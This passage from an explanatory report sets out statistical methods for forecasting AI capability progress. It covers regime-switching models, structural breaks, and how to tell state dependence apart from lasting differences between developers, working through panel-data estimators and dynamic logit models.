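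Kim and Nelson found evidence of duration dependence in US business cycles, but technology may behave differently. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records to track the best available performance on 204 measures of electronic components, such as memory speed. They counted an advance whenever the best performance rose by more than about 26% between successive observations, which were usually a year apart. This gave them 109 complete intervals between consecutive advances.

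Each further year since a component's last advance was associated with about 9% lower odds of another, the opposite of the duration dependence expected in an ageing phase. This link could come from slow changes in the general rate of advance, with no effect of waiting time itself. Randomly shuffling the dates of each component's advances across the whole period seldom produced a link this strong (*p* = 0.048), but shuffling them only within eight-year blocks, which allows the general rate to drift, often did (*p* = 0.72).

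These were waits between jumps, not lengths of phases, so the comparison with AI is loose. The jumps still help show whether fast phases are common. In a more detailed analysis of 29 measures, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. A model with long fast phases would fit those components poorly. AI's faster growth since 2024 has lasted more than a year, but that is one case.

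### Transition probabilities that depend on measured causes

A forecaster who knows what causes phases to end could let the transition probabilities vary with that cause. Hamilton's survey credits Diebold, Lee and Weinbach (1994) with showing how to fit such a model. A common form uses the sigmoid function:

P(stay in the phase next quarter) = σ(*a* + *b* × *x*)

Here *x* is the latest value of an indicator, and *b* sets how strongly it affects the chance of staying in the current phase. If *a* is 2.2 and *b* is 1, the chance of staying is 90% when *x* is at its average of 0. If *x* falls by one unit, the chance of staying drops to 77%, so the chance of leaving more than doubles. The filter works as before, but with a new transition matrix each quarter.

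In economics, the indicators have included the strength of the economy and other leading indicators of change, according to Filardo's *Choosing information variables for transition probabilities*. For AI, growth in computing power is an obvious candidate, since *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a model in which the growth of time horizons is proportional to it.

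The difficulty is again that there are few transitions, which *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) gives as the reason most applications keep the probabilities constant. With only one completed phase, any variable that rises steadily reaches its highest value in the phase's last quarter, which is also when the exit occurs. Computing power, revenue, the number of AI researchers and the phase's own age would therefore each appear to explain the end of the slow phase perfectly. The fitted value of *b* would grow without limit, and the data could not show which cause mattered.

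More indicators can make forecasts worse even when there are hundreds of events. M'Hamdi and Jeong predicted advances from four facts about each component's past frontier, then added twenty indicators of the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers. They tested both models on later years. The larger model ranked advances by likelihood less accurately in 15 of the 19 test years. It was also overconfident, since advances occurred only 10% of the time when it predicted a 30–40% chance. AI has one well-documented change of pace, compared with 262 advances in those test years, so a similar model fitted to AI would deserve very little trust.

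### Forecasts that allow for new kinds of phase

Hamilton's model assumes that the next phase will be one of those already in the data. This assumption suits business cycles, in which recessions and expansions alternate, but it may not hold for AI, which may never return to its 2022 pace and could next plateau or grow by 30 points a year. *Modelling Large Dimensional Datasets with Markov Switching Factor Models* (2022) links recurrent phases to business and financial cycles, and one-off breaks to events such as technological change.

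In Chib's (1998) model, each break starts a new phase with its own parameters, and the process never returns to an earlier one. The model alone doesn't show what to expect after the next break. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) addressed this by treating past phases as draws from a wider population. Its method estimates how long phases tend to last and how much they differ, then averages over possible futures in which new breaks may occur. It also allows for uncertainty about the population. The method predicted US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly for forecasts further ahead.

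A simplified calculation shows why the length of the forecast matters. Suppose the frontier is gaining 4 points a quarter and the pace has a 1-in-12 chance of changing each quarter, the mean from the ten-quarter example. After a change, the new pace comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 points a quarter and a standard deviation of 1.5, based roughly on the two known paces of 2 and 4. Each quarter's gain also has random scatter of 1.5 points, as before. The table shows the expected gain, plus or minus one standard deviation.

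| Forecast period | If the pace never changes | If breaks can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16.0 ± 3.0 | 15.2 ± 4.0 |
| 3 years | 48.0 ± 5.2 | 43.1 ± 11.1 |

Over one year, possible breaks widen the forecast range by about a third. Over three years they more than double it, because the effect of an early break has time to accumulate. Ho and colleagues' straight-line projection of 1.8 capability units over three years, or about 43 ECI points, is almost the same as the centre of the forecast with breaks. The risk of a change therefore affects the width of the forecast range much more than its centre.

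For AI, however, only two paces of progress have been observed, so the forecaster has to use judgement to fill in most of the population of possible phases, including how likely a complete plateau is. The method's advantage is that it makes this judgement explicit, so other people can alter it and see how the forecast changes.

### Has anyone applied these models to AI?

There appears to be no published Markov-switching model of an AI capability series as of December 2026. The closest work uses the idea of phases but does not estimate the probability of switching between them.

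*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the April 2024 breakpoint as punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change interrupted by rapid shifts. It also argues that the gaps between such shifts in AI have shrunk from decades to about a year. If so, a model with constant transition probabilities would understate the chance of another shift soon. But historians of any field tend to divide the recent past more finely, which would make the gaps appear to shrink even if they had not. The 2024 data also fit the idea imperfectly, because punctuated equilibrium implies a return to slow change after a leap, and the frontier kept growing at its faster pace for at least two years.

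Other forecasters specify a change of pace by hand. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* plots a scenario in which the doubling time for time horizons lengthens from 3.5 months to 7 months by the end of 2026. The scenario illustrates a slowdown but doesn't estimate its probability. Ge and colleagues' plateau forecast is similarly conditional on no further breakthrough. A switching model would require a probability for that breakthrough.

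### When data from several developers help

Because the frontier has so few transitions, a natural remedy is to use every developer's scores. This can help in two ways that depend on opposite assumptions.

If all developers share the same phase, their scores together identify it more clearly. Qin and Qu (2026) found this with US output in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*. A two-phase model of total output essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s, but the same kind of model found every official recession when they fitted it to 30 components of output at once. Adding up the components discards information unless the phases stand out equally clearly in each of them, because the noisier components don't get less weight in the total.

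Their model assumes that every component switches at the same time and that the remaining scatter is independent across components. The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose five developers share a phase, each follows the averages in the earlier example, and each gains 1.5 points in one quarter. The probability that they are in the fast phase falls from 0.9 to 0.01 if their scatter is independent, but only to 0.49 if the scatter has a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would be almost certain of a slowdown when the two phases were about equally likely.

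Developers' scores can move together for reasons other than a shared phase. A new generation of chips reaches several companies at about the same time, and published methods spread quickly. A revision of the index can change everyone's scores at once.

If all the series share a phase, including more of them also adds no transitions, because there is still only one history of switches from which to estimate how often they happen. The analyst gets more transitions only if developers change phase separately, as they sometimes do. For example, Meta's progress nearly stalled in the year to March 2026 while the frontier kept rising.

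If developers switched phases independently but with the same probabilities, five that each went ten quarters without leaving a fast phase would provide 50 quarters of evidence. With a uniform prior, the mean estimate of the chance of leaving in a given quarter would fall from 8% to 2%, and the upper bound from 24% to 6%. If the same forces kept all five in the fast phase, there would be only ten quarters of evidence, and the estimates would stay at 8% and 24%. The *panelPomp* software, described by Bretó, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), pools short series in this way and assumes that the units evolve independently.

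Developers may also differ in how often they switch phases. One compromise is to estimate a separate probability for each developer but pull it towards the group average, most strongly where data are scarce. For example, if a developer left a fast phase twice in ten quarters, its own data would suggest a 20% chance of leaving per quarter. If the group average were 10% and counted as much as ten quarters of data, the estimate would be 15%. *Bayesian nonparametric panel Markov-switching GARCH models* (2020) applies this idea to the volatility of financial returns.

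A model can also include both phases that all groups share and phases specific to one group. In *Business Cycles Across Space and Time*, Francis, Owyang and Soques (2021) found four groups of countries that had their own recessions in addition to global ones. A similar model for AI could distinguish an industry-wide slowdown from one that affected only developers short of chips. But it would have to estimate several kinds of transition from the few shifts AI developers have had so far.

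## Two explanations for repeated success by the same developer

If developers shift between rapid progress and plateaus separately, a forecaster needs to know whether some keep advancing because each success helps them achieve the next or because they have lasting advantages.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) uses the term "true state dependence" for a causal effect of past success on future success. For example, there is true state dependence if one of two identical developers gets lucky with a training run and is then more likely to succeed again as a result. The state dependence is spurious if past success predicts future success only because it reveals differences between developers that the analyst hasn't measured. A spurious link can still be useful for prediction, but relying on it leads to wrong predictions about what would happen if a developer's luck changed.

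### Four urns

Heckman explains the difference with urns that contain red and black balls. To apply this to AI, suppose each developer draws one ball per quarter from its own urn and puts it back. A red ball means that the developer sets a new record. The analyst can define a record as beating either the frontier or the developer's own previous best, as long as the definition stays the same throughout.

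| Urns | Meaning for AI developers | Does past success predict future success? | Does it cause future success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical and never change | Every developer always has the same chance | No | No |
| Differ for good | Some developers are always stronger | Yes | No |
| Start identical, and a red draw adds red balls | A record makes the next one likelier | Yes | Yes |
| Start identical, and random balls replace some of the contents whatever the draw | Developers grow stronger or weaker for unrelated reasons | Yes, but old results matter less | No |

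Streaks can occur by chance even when all developers are equally likely to succeed. If each developer has an independent 50% chance of setting a record each quarter, each has a one in eight chance of setting records three quarters in a row. Among eight developers, there is a 66% chance that at least one does so, but its streak doesn't help predict whether it will set a record in the fourth quarter.

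The red balls added after a red draw may stay for good, as when researchers keep what they have learned, or they may all disappear at the first black draw, as if a leader's new customers left as soon as it fell behind. In the second case, if only the first red draw in a run adds balls, a developer's chance of success depends only on whether its last attempt succeeded. This is called first-order state dependence.

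A developer's chances of success can also drift, meaning that they change for reasons other than its past results. For example, they may change because researchers retire. If researchers leave because the developer's last model failed, the change is due to state dependence rather than drift.

Several of these processes can operate at once. Heckman studied whether married women in the United States had paid work each year, and found that unobserved differences between them changed gradually, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. Recent work also seemed to make further work more likely for women aged 45–59, but there was no good evidence of this for those aged 30–44. For the older group, a model that ignored lasting differences overstated the effect of recent work, with an estimate about ten times that of the most general model and about five times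 that of the model Heckman preferred.

### Opposite causes, same numbers

Suppose half of all developers set a record with probability 0.8 every quarter and the other half with probability 0.2. Past results have no effect on anyone. Half of all attempts succeed, and the chance that a randomly chosen developer succeeds twice in a row is (0.8² + 0.2²) / 2, or 0.34. Therefore

P(advance after an advance) = 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68

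P(advance after a failure) = (0.50 − 0.34) / 0.50 = 0.32

An analyst who didn't know about the two types would find that a success more than doubled the chance of another. This is because 80% of the developers that have just advanced are the strong type, compared with 20% of those that have just failed.

Identical developers with first-order state dependence would produce the same figures if an advance in one quarter raised the chance of an advance in the next from 0.32 to 0.68. Pairs of consecutive quarters therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but runs of three can. The table also includes a drift case, in which each developer has a 10% chance per quarter of switching between the strong and weak types.

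| Last two quarters | Lasting differences | First-order state dependence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance, advance | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Failure, advance | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Advance, failure | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Failure, failure | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

With lasting differences, a second advance is further evidence that the developer is strong, so the chance of a third rises to 0.26 / 0.34, or 0.76. One failure and one advance cancel out, because both types produce that history equally often. The order of the results doesn't matter. With first-order state dependence, only the latest result matters. Drift falls between the two, because old results still count, but less than recent ones.

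The mixed histories are the most useful for telling lasting differences from first-order state dependence, but an analyst needs about 60 of them for an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.50 from 0.68 at the 5% significance level. About a third of histories are mixed, so the analyst needs roughly 180 runs of three quarters, which ten developers would supply over five years. Five developers followed for ten quarters would supply 40 runs, about 13 of them mixed.

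### When longer histories don't help

Some kinds of state dependence cannot be distinguished from lasting differences between developers, however long the histories. Suppose each developer has a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red means an advance, drawing black means a failure, and each draw adds another ball of the same colour, so failure also makes further failure more likely. The chance of an advance is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one advance, 3/4 after two, and 1/2 after one advance and one failure.

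Suppose instead that each developer has a fixed chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An analyst who sees only the results would calculate the same chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/2. The two models give the same chances for every possible history. Heckman's version is easier to detect because only red draws add balls, so the chance of success tends to rise over time.

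To tell the two models apart, an analyst needs an outside event that gives a developer a success or failure it would not otherwise have had. Such an event permanently changes the developer's chances of later success in a Pólya urn, but has no effect on them if they are fixed. Statistical methods for panel data use such events or make assumptions about how later outcomes depend on earlier ones.

### How one success could lead to another

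*Persistence of Innovation* (Peters, 2005) describes three ways innovation might lead to more innovation in ordinary firms. Profits from innovation can pay for new projects, which matters because outside investors find it hard to judge risky research. Firms also learn by innovating. Finally, a firm that has paid to set up a research department can't recover the cost by closing the department, so it has a reason to continue.

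The most obvious way one success could lead to another for an AI developer is through revenue, which pays for computing power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a cycle in which better models attract customers, whose payments fund the next models. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. These figures fit the cycle but don't show whether revenue drove capacity or capacity drove revenue. Friar also argues that more capacity would have brought in customers faster.

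A stall could hurt a developer through the same channel. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly customers leave an AI model that doesn't improve while rivals keep pace with the frontier. At the estimated rate of 2.78 log points a year, the model's market share would halve about every three months. But this rate applies to one version of a model, and a developer can keep the customers by releasing a better version.

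Computing power can also move quickly to a developer whose products are in growing demand. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it more than 220,000 processors within a month. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and that SpaceX had already moved its own AI training elsewhere. Anthropic said the deal would improve capacity for subscribers, so any effect on its next model would be indirect.

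User data are another possible channel. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that larger companies can train new models on data from people's use of older ones. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) states that feedback from the company's products, which have more than a billion active users, helps shape its research.

Models can also help with research directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, so the same money can serve 25% more use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. This help could become much more important if AI does more of the research. But rivals can often pay to use a model once it is released, so the developer's advantage may depend on how long it uses the model privately, though that is conjecture.

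Successful developers may also find it easier to hire. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked AI workers who moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. In the United States, a firm that had attracted twice as many AI workers as another later attracted slightly more than twice as many new ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that past hiring might attract new staff, or that some firms might have been more attractive all along. The two-type example has the same ambiguity.

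Firms also lost their central positions in this network more often than in the rest of the labour market. From one year to the next, 73% of the US firms in the top tenth stayed there, compared with 91% for other workers. The data cover firms such as banks and retailers as well as AI developers, and end before most of the recent competition for AI researchers.

Each of these channels is plausible, but the evidence concerns separate steps, such as hiring or revenue. The overall claim that one record makes another more likely is still conjecture.

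### How success could make the next one harder

A developer that has just made a large advance may have used up the easiest improvements. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, but also kept their strengths in particular categories. This suggests that negative dependence and lasting differences between developers can coexist, in which case they could partly cancel out in a simple table of successes and failures.

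Some of the catching up could be a statistical effect. If a model scores too low by chance, the developer's next model will probably look like a bigger improvement than it is. An analyst could mistake this for a real benefit of being behind.

Imitation also reduces the value of a lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Developers can also train their models on a rival's outputs, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing so. Imitation makes the leader less likely to set the next frontier record, even though it doesn't slow the leader's own progress. Success could therefore help a developer beat its own best score while making it harder to stay ahead of others, so it matters which kind of record is counted.

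Peters adds that a successful firm may hold back a new product to avoid undercutting its existing one, or because customers don't yet want anything better. Holding back would be risky when several AI developers are so closely matched. It might make more sense for a developer with a long lead, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this during GPT-4's year at the top.

### Lasting differences between developers

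Some developers may have better researchers, data, infrastructure or management. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that some developers use computing power more efficiently than others, although computing power itself accounted for most of the performance of frontier models.

Location also appears to matter. Epoch AI found that US developers had produced every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. An analyst who pooled US and Chinese developers without controlling for location would find that past frontier records predicted future ones, even if setting one record did not help a developer set another.

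Differences in infrastructure are less lasting. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A statistical model that gave each company a fixed level of strength would not capture this change. The change might be state dependence, if Anthropic's spending grew because its earlier models succeeded, or drift, if it grew for other reasons.

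Analysts who compare only developers with equal computing power, to remove lasting differences between them, can also remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. This happens if a record brings in revenue that pays for more computing power.

A developer's release policy can produce a streak of records even if the developer is no more able than its rivals. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which use more computing power per question than o3 and GPT-5, each took the record from the standard version by less than half a point in Epoch AI's figures. So in at least two of the seven cases where one OpenAI reasoning model replaced another at the top, the successor was a more powerful version of the same model. A developer that released only the strongest version, or released both on the same day, would have set fewer records with the same technology.

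### How long a stalled leader stays stalled

The explanations lead to very different forecasts after a failure. The table applies the two-type example and first-order state dependence to a leader that has just failed for the first time after three records, and to a developer that has failed four times in a row.

| | Three records, then a failure | Four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next record, lasting differences | 1.5 quarters | 5.0 quarters |
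| Average wait, state dependence | 3.1 quarters | 3.1 quarters |
| Chance of no record in the next year, lasting differences | 3% | 41% |
| Chance of no record, state dependence | 21% | 21% |

If differences between developers last, the leader's failure was probably bad luck, and it should recover quickly. If success feeds on itself, the leader lost its advantage when it failed, and its earlier records no longer help. If developers' abilities drift over time, a long stall suggests that the leader has become weaker, but a short one means little.

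Meta's recovery in 2026 came almost entirely from one model, Muse Spark, which shows that a stalled developer can recover in a single step. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a disappointing AI model didn't cut off its funds. A company that depends on selling access to its models might find it harder to recover. This is conjecture from one case, but state dependence may be stronger for some developers than for others.

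### Whether a one-off boost lasts

Suppose a temporary grant of computing power turns a failure into a success. Under first-order state dependence, the developer's chance of success is 0.36 higher in the next quarter, 0.13 higher in the one after, and 0.05 higher in the third. Over all later quarters, this adds about 0.56 successes on average. In a Pólya urn, the grant would permanently raise the developer's chance of success. If there are lasting differences between developers but no state dependence, the grant has no effect on success after it ends.

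Economists have the same disagreement about policy. In one theory Heckman describes, temporary measures against unemployment reduce it permanently because people who keep their jobs gain experience. In the other, those measures have no long-term effect. On subsidies for innovation, Peters similarly argues that if lasting differences explain repeated success, governments should try to change the characteristics that make firms innovative.

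A forecaster should also ask what caused a success. In the two-type example, an ordinary record is evidence that the developer is strong, so it raises the chance of success next time from 0.50 to 0.68. If any developer would have set the record with the same temporary help, it isn't evidence of strength, and the forecast should stay at 0.50. With first-order state dependence, the forecast is 0.68 in either case.

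### Whether the frontier slows when one developer does

If developers advance independently, others can keep advancing the frontier when the leader stalls. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of setting a frontier record each quarter, and two rivals each have a 50% chance. At least one of the three sets a record in 95% of quarters. If the leader stops setting records, at least one rival still sets one in 75% of quarters.

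State dependence could make the loss smaller, because the leader's customers and staff might move to its rivals and help them advance. Imitation could make the loss larger, because a follower that passes a stalled leader may no longer gain from copying it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader. If a follower gained 14 points a year, 8 from its own research and 6 from copying, the frontier would rise by only 8 points a year after the follower passed a stalled leader.

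The size of the lead also matters. After GPT-4, OpenAI's lead was so large that the frontier stayed flat until rivals caught up. In August 2026, Anthropic's best public model was only 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If only Anthropic had stalled then, the frontier would hardly have slowed, provided OpenAI did not depend on copying Anthropic.

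## Statistical methods that separate state dependence from developer differences

Counting how often success follows success can't separate state dependence from lasting differences between developers. Economists have developed methods for this problem using panels of workers, households and firms, often with hundreds or thousands of members. An AI panel might have ten developers, too few for several of these methods to work.

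### Why two simple regressions miss in opposite directions

Start with a continuous outcome, such as the number of ECI points a developer gains each quarter. In the simplest model,

*y*ₜ = *α* + *ρ* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

where *y*ₜ is the gain in quarter *t* and *u*ₜ is a random shock. The developer effect *α* covers everything constant about a developer, so each developer has its own. The coefficient *ρ*, which all developers share, measures state dependence. If *α* is 2 points and *ρ* is 0.5, the developer averages 2 / (1 − 0.5), or 4 points a quarter. After an unusually good quarter of 6 points, it would gain 5 points on average in the next quarter and 4.5 in the one after.

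An analyst who pools the data gives every developer the same intercept. As Heckman explains, the differences between developers then end up in the error term. Strong developers tend to have both a large previous gain and a positive error, so the estimate of *ρ* is too high. With many developers, it approaches

*ρ* + *s* × (1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the share of the variation in gains that comes from lasting differences. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, the estimate is 0.7. If past gains have no effect at all, the estimate equals *s*. In the earlier two-type example, in which half of the developers succeed 80% of the time and half 20%, *s* is 0.36. That is exactly the gap between the 68% success rate after an advance and the 32% rate after a failure.

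Estimating a separate intercept for each developer removes the lasting differences between developers, but it makes the estimated effect of past gains too low. It amounts to subtracting each developer's average from its gains. The resulting deviations must add up to zero, so an above-average quarter must be offset by below-average ones in the same short history. Even if past gains had no effect, the estimate would be about −0.13 in a panel with eight gains to predict per developer.

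Economists call this Nickell bias, after Nickell's 1981 derivation. With *T* gains to predict per developer, it is roughly

−(1 + *ρ*) / (*T* − 1)

For a *ρ* of 0.5 and a *T* of 8, the approximation gives a bias of −0.21 and the exact formula gives −0.20, so the analyst would estimate *ρ* at about 0.3. *Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025), a survey of these methods, gives a similar approximation with *T* in place of *T* − 1. Under both approximations, doubling the length of the histories roughly halves the bias, but adding developers does not change it. The standard error would be about 0.10 with ten developers and 0.03 with a hundred, but the estimates would still center on about 0.3.

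The two regressions are still useful together because they can give a range for the true value. In this example, the true value lies between the pooled estimate of 0.7 and the estimate of 0.3 from the regression with developer effects. If the two estimates were close together, the range would be narrow, though with ten developers, chance alone could push either estimate past the true value.

The analyst can also add the approximate bias back to the estimate. Bonhomme describes a correction that adds (1 + estimate) / *T*, which raises an estimate of 0.295 to 0.46. The split-panel jackknife doesn't need a formula for the bias. The analyst estimates *ρ* from the first and second halves of the histories, as well as from the full histories. The half-estimates have about twice the bias of the full estimate, so doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the half-estimates cancels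 most of it. Here the half-estimates would average 0.089, so the corrected estimate would be 2 × 0.295 − 0.089, or about 0.50.

*xtlp* (2026), which introduces software for such corrections, reports that the jackknife gave confidence intervals with close to the intended coverage in simulations. But the method works only if both halves of the panel follow the same process. In a panel of AI developers from 2023 to 2025, the halves would fall on either side of the 2024 acceleration. The jackknife also makes the estimate noisier, because it relies on even shorter histories.

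An analyst studying the effect of something else on progress, such as a new data centre, cannot safely avoid Nickell bias by dropping the previous gain from the regression. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) shows that leaving out past outcomes can itself bias the estimated effect. In all of its simulations, this bias was larger than Nickell bias, even when the treatment was random. The paper recommends including past outcomes and then correcting the resulting Nickell bias. Nickell bias can also appear when an analyst regresses later outcomes directly on an earlier event. According to *xtlp*, this often makes the aftermath of financial crises look milder than it was. It could likewise lead an analyst to underestimate how long a failed model sets a developer back.

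### Using older gains as instruments

Anderson and Hsiao removed the developer effect in a different way in the early 1980s. Subtracting each quarter's equation from the next gives

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *ρ* × (*y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂) + (*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁)

The developer effect has gone, but an ordinary regression would still fail. The shock *u*ₜ₋₁ is part of *y*ₜ₋₁, so it appears on both sides of the plus sign with opposite signs. Anderson and Hsiao's solution was an instrument, meaning a variable that predicts the change in the previous gain but is unrelated to the new error. The gain from two quarters ago, *y*ₜ₋₂, qualifies if shocks are independent over time, because it came before both of the shocks in the equation. The estimate is

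sum of *y*ₜ₋₂ × (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁), divided by sum of *y*ₜ₋₂ × (*y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂)

with both sums taken over all developers and quarters.

This approach has no Nickell bias in large panels, but it leaves most of the information unused. With *ρ* at 0.5 and lasting differences between developers making up 40% of the variation, the instrument explains only 15% of the variation in the change it is used to predict. By a rough large-sample calculation, ten developers would give a 95% interval for *ρ* of about ±0.5, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 220 developers. If *ρ* were 0.9, the instrument would explain only 3%, and the estimate would be extremely imprecise.

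Arellano and Bond (1991) improved precision by using every older gain as an instrument, weighted by how informative it is. With eight gains to predict, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 instruments. That works well with a thousand firms, but with only ten developers, 28 instruments are enough to reproduce almost any series of changes, including the random part they were supposed to exclude, so the bias returns. Bonhomme reports that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of developers, whereas Nickell bias shrinks in proportion to the number of periods, so the method gains little when the two numbers are similar. The usual way of choosing the weights also fails, because ten developers don't provide enough information to estimate how 28 instruments vary together.

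Arellano and Bover, and later Blundell and Bond, added further instruments for when the older gains predict too little. These instruments also require the link between a developer's lasting strength and its gains to be the same in every period. A recently founded company that is still building up would probably violate this assumption, and many AI developers are young. The extra instruments also make the small number of developers a bigger problem.

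Another problem with AI data is that a chance error in one model's score distorts its developer's gains in two neighbouring quarters, and subtracting one quarter's equation from the next spreads the error further. The gains from two and three quarters ago are then no longer valid instruments, so the analyst has to go back four quarters. At a *ρ* of 0.5, the gain from four quarters ago explains only about 1% of the change being instrumented, compared with 15% for the gain from two quarters ago.

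### When the outcome is yes or no

Because releases are irregular, it may be more natural to record only whether the developer advanced, with *y*ₜ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The dynamic logit model is

P(*y*ₜ = 1) = σ(*α* + *γ* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *β* × *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is an optional covariate such as computing power, and *γ* now measures state dependence. An advance multiplies the odds of another one by *e*^*γ*. In the earlier example of identical developers, whose chance of advancing was 68% after an advance and 32% after a failure, *γ* is 1.5 and the odds ratio is about 4.5. The dynamic probit is the same except that the cumulative normal curve Φ replaces the sigmoid σ.

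Developer effects are much harder to remove here, because subtracting averages or neighbouring quarters no longer works. The analyst could estimate each *α* along with *γ*, but each *α* is estimated from only a few results, and every added developer brings a new *α*. The errors in these intercepts bias the estimate of *γ*. Honoré and Weidner (2020), in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, trace this incidental-parameters problem to work by Neyman and Scott in 1948.

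The contamination can be severe. Suppose every developer has a 50% chance of advancing each quarter, whatever happened before, and the analyst has four quarters of results for each of a very large number of developers. Estimating a separate intercept for each developer would give a *γ* of about −2.1 although the true value is 0, so an advance would appear to cut the odds of another by a factor of eight.

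A random-effects model avoids estimating the intercepts one by one. The analyst assumes that they follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it. The analyst must also decide how to treat each developer's first observed result. In the two-type example, a developer that advanced in the first observed quarter is probably the strong type. An analyst who treats that result as unrelated to strength will attribute the resulting persistence to *γ*. Arulampalam and Stewart explain that this initial-conditions problem arises because the equation contains both the past outcome and an unobserved strength, and the two are correlated. In a panel of AI developers that starts in 2023, OpenAI's first observed result would come after years of earlier work.

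Wooldridge (2005), in *Simple solutions to the initial conditions problem*, proposed modelling the developer effect given the first result, instead of trying to explain the first result itself. Without covariates, the assumption is

*α* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × *y*₁ + *c*

where *y*₁ is the first observed result and *c* is normally distributed with a mean of zero. Substituting this into the probit gives

P(*y*ₜ = 1) = Φ(*γ* × *y*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₀ + *a*₁ × *y*₁ + *c*)

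The likelihood of a developer's history is the product of these probabilities from the second quarter onwards, averaged over *c*. Standard random-effects software can fit the model because *y*₁ is an ordinary explanatory variable. The coefficient *a*₁ measures how strength varies with the first result, and *γ* measures the effect of the latest result beyond that.

With covariates, Wooldridge's version adds each covariate's value in every period to the equation for *α*. Many analysts add only each developer's average to keep the equation short, but Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2013) warn in *Avoiding biased versions of Wooldridge's simple solution to the initial conditions problem* that this can cause severe bias. With ten AI developers, the full version is also a problem, because over twelve quarters computing power alone would add eleven coefficients to an equation that describes only ten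 developer effects. Even without covariates, ten developers are too few to show whether their hidden strengths follow a normal distribution, and those strengths probably wouldn't in an industry with a few very strong companies and many weaker ones.

### A comparison in which the developer's strength cancels out

The logit model allows a test for state dependence without any assumption about developers' strengths. The test compares two possible four-quarter histories for a developer that advanced in the first quarter, 1,1,0,0 and 1,0,1,0, where 1 is an advance and 0 is a failure.

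After an advance, the chance of another is *e*^(*α*+*γ*) / (1 + *e*^(*α*+*γ*)), and after a failure it is *e*^*α* / (1 + *e*^*α*). Multiplying the three steps of each history gives

P(1,1,0,0) ∝ *e*^(*α*+*γ*) / [(1 + *e*^(*α*+*γ*))² × (1 + *e*^*α*)]

P(1,0,1,0) ∝ *e*^*α* / [(1 + *e*^(*α*+*γ*))² × (1 + *e*^*α*)]

The denominators are identical, because in both histories two of the three steps follow an advance and one follows a failure. Dividing one by the other leaves

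P(1,1,0,0) / P(1,0,1,0) = *e*^*γ*

The ratio of the two histories' probabilities does not depend on the developer's own propensity *α*. If past success has no effect, a developer that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time will each produce the clustered history as often as the alternating one. If *γ* is 1.5, both will produce the clustered history 4.5 times as often. The same ratio holds for 0,0,1,1 against 0,1,0,1. Chamberlain introduced this argument in the 1980s for models without covariates. To estimate *γ*, the analyst counts the clustered and alternating histories and takes the logarithm of the ratio of clustered to alternating.

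Covariates make the cancellation harder. Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000) showed in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* that it still works if the covariate has the same value in the third and fourth quarters. When exact matches are rare, their method gives more weight to developers whose values in those two quarters are close, but the estimate then improves more slowly as data are added. An AI developer whose computing power grows every quarter may have no close matches.

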